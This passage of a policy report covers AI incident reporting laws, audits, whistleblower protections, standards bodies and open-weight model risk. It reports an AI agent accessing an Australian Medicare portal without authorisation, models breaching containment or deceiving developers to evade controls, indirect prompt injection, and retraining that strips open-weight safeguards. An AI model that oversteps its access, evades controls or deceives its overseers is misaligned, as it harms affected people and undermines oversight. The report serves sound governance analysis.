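The main objection is that circulating a report also circulates the technique. Suppose each organisation that receives a working jailbreak has a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 4% if two organisations receive it and about 33% if twenty do.

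A clearinghouse can reduce that risk by trying the jailbreak on each model itself and sending the prompts only to developers whose models fail. If four of the twenty need the prompts, the chance that one of them leaks is about 8%. Government bodies usually need to know only how severe the flaw is and when the developer expects to fix it. The clearinghouse would still hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal, so it would need excellent security. But jailbreaks may become public even without a clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find them post them on X instead of signing a nondisclosure agreement.

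A central body can also be too slow. At the end of 2025, the US government's National Vulnerability Database had a backlog of more than 27,000 reports of software flaws to analyse, according to a Commerce Department audit described in *Policy Pulse*. If an AI clearinghouse fell that far behind, embargoes would expire before anyone had read the reports.

### What developers must report by law

The table compares three laws on incident reporting. The American columns are based on California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and its voluntary code of practice adds fixed deadlines, listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

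| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What triggers a report | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same as California |
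| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for imminent risk, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risk, the same as California |
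| What becomes public | The Act doesn't require publication of the reports | An anonymised yearly summary for the legislature and governor, from January 2027; the reports are exempt from public records law | An anonymised yearly summary for state leaders, from January 2028; the reports are exempt from public records law |
| In effect | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps create or release a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

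A jailbreak alone triggers none of these duties. If a researcher shows a developer that its model will guide anyone through making a nerve agent, the developer doesn't have to report it to California unless harm follows. It doesn't even have to report the theft of its model's weights unless someone dies or is injured as a result. Most of the incidents on California's list are disasters that officials would probably hear about anyway. The exception is a model that deceives its developer, which the developer must report even if no one has been hurt. Legislators had some reason to keep the list narrow, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious one.

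New York's deadline is much harder to postpone than California's. Under California's rule, a company might argue that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until it finished a three-week investigation. New York's 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

The European reports also give officials more information than California's. California's form covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. Developers that follow the European code must also report the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. They send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Officials need this more detailed kind of report to prevent similar incidents at other companies.

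The European code also does more to bring in outside findings. It tells developers to look for incidents in news reports and research papers, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. In California, the public can report critical safety incidents directly to the state, but Cal OES is not required to review those reports, only the ones from developers.

The American fines are small for companies this large. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

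As of November 2026, there was no public evidence of how many incident reports California or the EU's AI Office had received, or that either had acted on one, so it is hard to tell whether the reports have been useful. California has a working portal for them, but Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which describes the portal, gives no count of filings. Rishi Bommasani told the Mountain View Voice that only three of 13 companies his group had studied regularly reported incidents. He expects SB 53's effect to depend heavily on the responsible agencies' resources and enforcement.

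### Audits and embedded evaluators

A developer can report only the problems it has noticed, and it may prefer not to report those. An outside auditor can check for problems the developer missed or didn't report. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a model, but doesn't require them to use any.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay leaves time to train auditors, since few people have done this work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

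The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read this material on the premises and take no notes. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

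The state can learn from this report whether the developer complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, and how good its internal controls are, but not necessarily whether the model is safe. If a framework requires one afternoon of jailbreak testing before each release, the auditor can confirm that the testing took place, but the law doesn't require her to repeat the tests or find out what longer testing would have uncovered. The developer also chooses its auditor, who may want to be rehired the next year. A public registry of auditors, which California has pursued, could help a state see who does this work and exclude those with conflicts of interest, but it would contain no findings about any model.

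Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. They could see a problem in an unreleased model months before a yearly auditor reads about it, but the government will learn of it only if their terms allow them to disclose it. OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a confidentiality agreement can limit an evaluator who has excellent access. Either company could also withdraw its pledge.

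President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the government will learn from it only what the companies agree to share.

### Whistleblowers

Developers deliberately leave some facts out of their reports. Suppose a company's published framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and a manager skips the test to meet a launch date. The engineer assigned to run it may be the only person willing to tell the government.

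SB 53 protects employees who report their company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the act, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. It also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to address the problem. If an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the whistleblower every month on their response to the report.

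These special protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesman who overheard the manager would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees in general when they report suspected violations of law. SB 53 also doesn't protect the engineer if she goes to a newspaper or to UK AISI. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, but Illinois's law does.

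The public will see little of what whistleblowers say, as with incident reports. California's public records law exempts whistleblowers' reports, and the attorney general's first anonymised summary of them is due in January 2027.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified on September 10, 84 days after it occurred.

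Since discovery came no earlier than August 1, at least 44 of those days passed before anyone could have reported anything. Notice then took another 10 to 40 days. The table shows when each deadline would have expired, assuming that the duty applied and that OpenAI knew enough on the day of discovery to start the clock:

| Deadline | Latest report if discovery was on August 1 | Latest report if discovery was on August 31 |
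|---|---|---|
| EU code, most severe incidents (2 days) | August 3 | September 2 |
| New York (72 hours) | August 4 | September 3 |
| California, and the EU code's longest deadline (15 days) | August 16 | September 15 |

A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by 7 to 37 days. A 15-day deadline might have brought it forward by as much as 25 days, or not at all if discovery came late in the month.

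On the known facts, though, probably none of the three duties applied. New York's law wasn't yet in effect. California's was, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, and access to one portal falls far short of a catastrophe. Under that law, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the agent had also deceived the company to escape its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, and includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An agent's access to patients' records might meet that definition if it happened in France, but probably not if it happened in Australia.

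The reports would also have gone to the wrong government. California's law lets the state share the reports it receives with its own agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office can, but doesn't have to, send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include Australia's.

Whistleblower protection would have helped little. An OpenAI safety employee who learned of the access in August could have told California's attorney general, but SB 53 would have protected her only if she reasonably suspected a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. An Illinois-style audit is annual, so it would have shortened the delay only if the auditor had reviewed the agent's logs that summer.

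To cover this case, a law would need to require developers to report any unauthorised access by their agents to someone else's computer system, whether or not anyone was hurt, and to notify the system's owner directly. With a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard by September 3 at the latest. But even if the access had been discovered on August 1, the notice could have arrived as late as August 4, 47 days after the access. To shorten the delay before discovery, OpenAI would have had to review its agents' activity more closely, or let an embedded evaluator do so.

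## Expert reports, consultations and technical standards

Most AI security research takes months or years to reach officials because it goes through expert reports, public consultations, standards bodies and standing scientific panels, whereas an incident report can reach them within days. The people who run these channels decide which findings officials see, and usually nobody has to respond to them.

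| Channel | Who selects the evidence | Who writes the text | Who must answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned expert report | Experts chosen by a government | The same experts | Usually nobody |
| Public consultation | Whoever sends a reply | Officials | A US agency making a binding rule must respond to significant comments. For voluntary guidance, usually nobody |
| Standards body | Committee members, many of them from companies | The committee | The committee itself, when people comment on its drafts |
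| EU scientific panel | The panel's members | The members | The EU's AI Office, if the panel sends a formal alert |

### From a veto to a law

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three people for advice on governing AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their team published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, collected comments and released the final version on June 17. The draft's 24 reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of forecasts of AI disaster.

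The team reviewed existing research instead of running its own tests. It based its account of the risks on the first International AI Safety Report, which it said offered clear evidence of harm from scams and "unclear but growing" evidence on AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. By June the team thought the evidence on biological and chemical weapons had grown since its March draft. It noted, for example, that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. The trial by Hong and colleagues later suggested that such scores are a poor guide to what beginners can do in a laboratory.

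Newsom could probably have predicted part of the advice from his choice of advisers. Li and the report's co-lead writer, Rishi Bommasani, had already argued in academic work for focusing on marginal risk and for policies that produce more evidence, and the report recommends both. It takes no position on any particular bill, but most of its recommendations have a counterpart in SB 53:

| Recommendation | What SB 53 does | What SB 1047 would have done |
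|---|---|---|
| Make companies publish information about their systems | Requires safety frameworks and reports on new models | Required developers to publish redacted safety plans |
| Collect reports of harm after release | Requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state | Required reports to the attorney general |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks | Protected employees |
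| Keep the law's thresholds up to date | Tells a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes | Let a state agency change the thresholds by regulation |
| Have outsiders evaluate models | Requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Required a yearly outside audit |
| Give those evaluators a safe harbor | Nothing | Nothing |

SB 53 weakened the proposal on outside evaluation to a requirement that developers disclose such evaluations, and it omitted the safe harbor for researchers. The law therefore gives no new legal protection to Californians who jailbreak a chatbot to check its developer's published claims.

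The timing is better evidence of the report's influence than the similarities, which alone would prove little because SB 1047 already contained versions of nearly everything in the table before the report was written. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* records that the month after the report's final version came out, Senator Wiener amended SB 53 to include its findings. A California Assembly committee analysis states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also describes the law as adopting "key elements" of the report, though that is an outside comparison of the two texts.

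The report has a smaller role in the law itself. One finding in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) cites it, along with hearing testimony, as reflecting advances in what models can do, but does not credit the report with any provision. Others also shaped the bill, including the three advocacy groups that a California Legislature floor analysis lists as its sponsors.

The report probably mattered most by showing what legislation could pass. Newsom's own advisers had emphasised transparency, so Wiener knew which parts of the old bill the governor would find awkward to veto. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the old bill.

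### A summary that recommends nothing

The International AI Safety Report reaches more governments than California's report, but has the narrower task of summarising the evidence without recommending policy. Bengio chairs it, and 96 experts contributed to the first edition. The second, published in February 2026, has the backing of 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

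The report can win the backing of so many governments partly because it makes no recommendations. A ministry that wants to license frontier models and one that wants no new rules can both accept the same account of how often jailbreaks work. But no government has to say what it will do about the findings, and politicians can accurately quote only the parts that support their position. On loss of control, for example, the 2026 edition records that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others consider such catastrophic outcomes implausible.

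A yearly summary also goes out of date quickly. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025, which reduced the delay for readers who follow the subject closely. A legislature that relies on a second report, as California's did, faces that report's delay as well.

### The EU's scientific panel

Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of outside scientists can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. *Article 90* of the Act allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it.

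*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedure for sending alerts. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but more than half of the panel, at least 31 people, must vote to send it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information from the developer, evaluate the model, request changes or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the two weeks start only when it has received everything.

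The Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so even a unanimous panel cannot force it to act. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons for refusing the panel's request for information from a developer, but not for closing an alert. It also leaves alerts off the list of documents that the panel's secretariat must publish.

The panel had apparently not used this power by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 25, mentions no alert, though an unpublished one is possible. The panel has had some influence without issuing an alert. After a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model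 had breached containment, and to say whether it had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. These are good questions, though the AI Office is relying on the companies' own accounts.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel during the year from August 2025, before the AI Office gained full investigative powers. The Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months into that year.

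The membership of the EU's AI scientific panel also reflects a political bargain. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, complained that member states had pressed for national quotas, although small countries might have no expert on the most advanced models (Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*). He wanted people with direct experience of testing models from outside the companies that develop them. The Commission found at least some, and the members listed in its *AI Scientific Panel* include Bengio and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. At least four-fifths of the 60 members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and 49 count towards this quota, one more than the minimum.

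Panel members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. These rules are stricter than those for most expert reports that governments commission. The Irish Times reported that the Commission has also hired METR and other outside specialists to help it spot signs of models evading human oversight. These contractors can do detailed work that the panel's 60 part-time advisers cannot, but they have no right to send an alert.

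### Asking the public

Anyone can submit evidence to a consultation, but officials choose the question. The Commission is asking for comments on a questionnaire that some users of high-risk AI systems will have to complete about the effects on people's rights. Comments are open until January 15, 2027, and organisations could volunteer by December 4 to try the draft themselves, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Officials could learn more from the trial than from the comments, because a company can easily write that a form is too long, but a volunteer can report how much staff time it took and which questions they couldn't answer.

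Security researchers are at a disadvantage in consultations. Large developers employ lawyers to write responses, while academics get little credit for turning months of work on a jailbreak into a ten-page submission. Researchers also have to supply the right kind of evidence, which they failed to do in the 2024 copyright proceedings.

Officials can improve a consultation with little effort by publishing what they did with the replies. The California team did this voluntarily in its final report, which summarises the comments and criticism the team received and lists the changes it made. A researcher whose finding the team rejected can at least see whether the team understood it. NIST could do the same for its draft guidance on measuring uplift. That guidance is voluntary, so the legal duty to answer comments on binding rules doesn't apply.

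### How an attack becomes a standard

Prompt injection shows how long a research result can take to become a standard. In February 2023 Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues demonstrated the attack through web pages that an AI assistant reads. NIST included it, under the name indirect prompt injection, in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems in January 2024, 11 months later. It published a revised edition in March 2025. (Abdelnabi and another of the paper's authors, Mario Fritz, now sit on the EU's panel.)

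NIST can move this fast because it does not need a committee vote. Its staff write the catalogue with invited authors, who have included a university professor, employees of a security company and, for the 2025 edition, researchers from the British and American AI institutes. They publish a draft, take comments and revise it. But the catalogue only provides a common vocabulary. In August 2025, when the attack was two and a half years old, NIST proposed to turn the catalogue into instructions by adapting its general list of security controls, which federal agencies already use, to AI systems.

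European standards take longer, partly because they carry more legal weight. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to withstand data poisoning and other attacks. A company that follows an approved standard gets a legal presumption that it complies. The process has five stages:

1. The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies. It did so in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025.
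2. A joint committee writes the drafts. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send the experts.
3. The national bodies collect public comments on each draft and vote on it.
4. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies may vote again.
5. The Commission checks the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

The committee missed the deadline. Its first draft written for the Act reached the public comment stage in October 2025, 29 months after the request. EU lawmakers then postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026, partly because the standards weren't ready. The duty to complete the questionnaire on people's rights, for example, now starts on December 2, 2027.

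Models change much faster than this. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fivefold in the 11 months NIST took to catalogue indirect prompt injection, and about thirtyfold in the 23 months the Commission originally allowed for the European standards.

Standards committees are better suited to writing rules about how companies build and monitor systems than to setting test scores or listing attacks, because such rules can remain useful as models become more capable. If a standard requires a model to resist a particular list of jailbreaks, attackers will have new ones before the committee votes. A requirement that a company stop an email assistant from forwarding messages without the user's approval will still be useful with a much more capable model.

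### Who can afford to attend

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of the members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Industry members can help because engineers who run AI systems know which protections work in practice. But an engineer whose employer will have to follow the standard has a reason to prefer requirements that the employer already meets. The work can also take years, and doctoral students can't treat that time as a business expense the way companies can.

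The EU pays for organisations representing consumers and workers to take part in standards work, but the national bodies hold the votes. The EU also has an Advisory Forum that brings outside interests into discussions of the AI Act. In November its members elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights group to represent non-commercial views and one from a Portuguese AI company to represent commercial ones. Neither arrangement specifically helps security researchers. Paying a few of them for their time on the standards committee would cost little and let the people who found an attack explain why a proposed defence won't stop it.

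Fixed review dates can reduce the damage from delay. The California report recommended that policymakers keep thresholds adaptable and be willing to replace the metric as well as the number. SB 53's yearly review partly follows this advice, although the department can only recommend changes and the legislature can ignore them. Fixed reviews would also suit the EU's alerts. If the AI Office had to publish a short, redacted explanation whenever it closed an alert, and review the model again after six months, it couldn't silently drop the panel's warning.

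UK AISI is trying to produce standards faster. In a letter to the prime minister published on November 30, 2026, its leaders promised draft voluntary industry standards within weeks, according to Inc. Russia. The standards would cover the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated AI research and risk management. The leaders warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what those models can do. Because UK AISI both runs the tests and writes the standards, it can skip years of committee work. But the letter relies heavily on developers' own figures, and developers will be free to ignore the standards.

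## Rules for published and stolen model weights

The Commerce Department could cut off access to Claude Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. No government can do this once people have copied a model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. A rule about weights therefore has to take effect before anyone copies them.

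In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned from outside testing that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model's weights are open and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

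### Whether safeguards can survive

Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they retrain it for harmless purposes.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But attackers don't all need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because one capable team can do it and publish the altered copy for everyone else.

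Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, and their papers often report that a defence withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences held for only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. A step is one small adjustment to the weights and can use several examples, so the figures are not directly comparable, but outside teams have repeatedly broken safeguards designed to resist tampering. Officials should therefore discount a developer's claim of tamper resistance until someone else has tested it. Defences that last longer also tend to make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

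Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, because retraining then has less dangerous knowledge to restore. Models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of hostile retraining, and in one 2025 experiment the filtering needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtering also removed many harmless documents. But thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle might be finding suitable training material, but researchers don't yet know how much that would slow an attacker.

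Filtering training data seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons. A version of it did little for gpt-oss. Researchers don't know whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Hacking is the one ability that decides whether Executive Order 14409 covers a model. Even a model that never learned about biological threats can answer questions about them if the user gives it a textbook. A November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) called the techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models immature, and Casper and colleagues still describe the field as nascent.

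Developers can at least measure the problem before publishing a model by retraining it as an attacker would. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Without this test, a low score on dangerous tasks shows how the model performs as released but gives little evidence of what it could do after an attacker retrained it.

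### The American decision to monitor

The NTIA (2024) studied open weights for the US government. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* describes three options: restricting publication, monitoring the models, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring because it found too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future.

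NTIA's *Recommendations* asked the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds officials had set in advance, and act if a risk crossed one. Each risk would have its own warning signs and a list of possible responses. Officials would also track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. A restriction can be fully effective only during that time.

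The plan depended on the government being able to carry it out, but NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. NTIA also conceded that its report gave relatively little insight into future releases.

The government has kept to the NTIA report's advice against restrictions but followed the rest only in part. President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the report in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged open-weight models. CAISI has since tested at least one leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, with UK AISI. But the government has apparently published no thresholds for open weights, and its framework for covered frontier models is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats a model differently when the developer plans to publish the weights. The NTIA also noted that officials might use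 export law to restrict weights. The Commerce Department has now used that law against a closed model, which makes a similar attempt against an open one more plausible.

Other governments mostly regulate the developer and leave publication legal. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-licence models from some paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the EU's code of practice calls for developers of those riskier models to evaluate them, test them as an adversary would, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or its systemic risk takes on a developer's duties. That rule is reasonable for a company that adapts a model for sale, but a criminal who strips out the safeguards won't comply with it.

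California's and New York's laws apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights. In China, a national standards committee has asked developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses.

### How far behind open-weight models are

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the policymaking runway for hacking in July 2026. It tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security and the hardest to an expert. The models had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. They also had ten runs, of up to 100 million tokens each, at The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

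| Open-weight model | Short tasks | 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was more than 7 months behind on the long attack. UK AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when the testers asked again.

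The simulated networks had no active defenders. The tests also covered only hacking, so the lag might be quite different for biology. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Most importantly, UK AISI warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

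Kimi K3 is an early sign that open-weight models may take longer to catch up. The British and American institutes found it better at offensive hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This result doesn't rule out a lag of seven months, because Kimi K3's developer had planned to publish the weights only about four months after Mythos Preview appeared.

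If the lag holds, keeping a closed model off the market delays the spread of its hacking ability by 4 to 7 months. A hospital that needs six months to replace vulnerable software would finish one month before criminals can download a comparable model if the lag is seven months, but two months after if it is four. The delay is useful only if defenders start work at once, ideally with access to the closed model. Once the lag has passed, restricting the closed model mainly burdens honest users, because criminals have an alternative.

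A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long.

### Whether to restrict publication

The case for restricting publication is strongest for a model that would give attackers a serious new ability. Suppose a closed model's safeguards stop 90 of every 100 people who try to misuse it. Once the developer publishes the weights, nearly all 100 can succeed, so the same ability leads to about ten times as much misuse. Z.AI and Concordia AI accept this reasoning, even though Z.AI publishes model weights itself. They recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models and would judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could do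 with it.

However, open weights give outside researchers deep access that developers of closed models rarely grant. DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers examine a model close to the frontier, and one UK AISI team's research partly depends on access to weights. A clinic can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own network without sending patient records to another company. The clinic also doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw the model, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5.

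Open weights also push prices down. UK AISI calculated that tasks both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. At the lower price, a small security firm can afford far more testing, but a criminal can also afford far more attempts.

An American ban would give up many of these benefits without stopping the models that currently matter most. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese developers, and Americans could still download them from abroad. The NTIA recognised in 2024 that restrictions would depend heavily on international agreement. A ban by one country makes more sense for a model well ahead of everything already available for download, because it would keep a new ability out of criminals' hands for some time.

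Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI says it first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives defenders a head start and lets the developer reconsider publication if testers find something alarming, but it doesn't make the weights safer once they are public.

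A sensible rule would require developers of the most capable models to let an outside team try to remove the safeguards before publication, and to compare the altered model with models already available for download. Officials could delay publication if the altered model gave attackers a serious advantage over the existing ones. Developers would have to spend some time and money on testing, but the rule would not apply to most open-weight models. The tests would also produce the evidence that the NTIA lacked.

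### Protecting weights from thieves

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gains the same freedom to remove its safeguards, while researchers and defenders gain nothing. They may not even know that the theft has happened. In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of security by the attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker |
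|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional who tries an easy opportunity |
| 3 | A cybercrime group, or an insider such as a bribed engineer |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation |
| 5 | One of the most capable state agencies, on an operation it treats as a top priority |

The levels let officials discuss security without listing every lock and password rule. They also show why a company can be well protected against criminals and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

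RAND's work has influenced companies more directly than it has law. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, lists it among the many standards that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on for their security frameworks. The EU's code of practice asks developers to protect their riskiest models against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a state. That is close to RAND's level 3, although the code doesn't set a numbered level. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but lets them decide how strong that protection is.

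Under the European code, a developer doesn't have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, and the commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. Each advance in open-weight models can therefore reduce the number of closed models that developers must guard.

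### Four ways to govern security

Mitch and colleagues studied how American security rules work in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to design four approaches for AI:

| Approach | What the government must do | Security that RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Pass a law, staff a regulator, inspect companies, attack their systems as a test and punish violations | High |
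| Authorisation for federal use | Write security conditions into purchasing rules, accredit auditors and decide which developers qualify | Medium |
| Industry certification | Send non-voting representatives to a body that developers run themselves | Medium to low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Help write standards, share intelligence, and offer test attacks and staff vetting | Low |

The mandatory approach would place the heaviest duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The regulator would aim for protection at roughly RAND levels 3 and 4, and could halt a model's training or release until the developer fixed a critical problem. In the report's example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum, plus daily penalties until the company fixes the problem.

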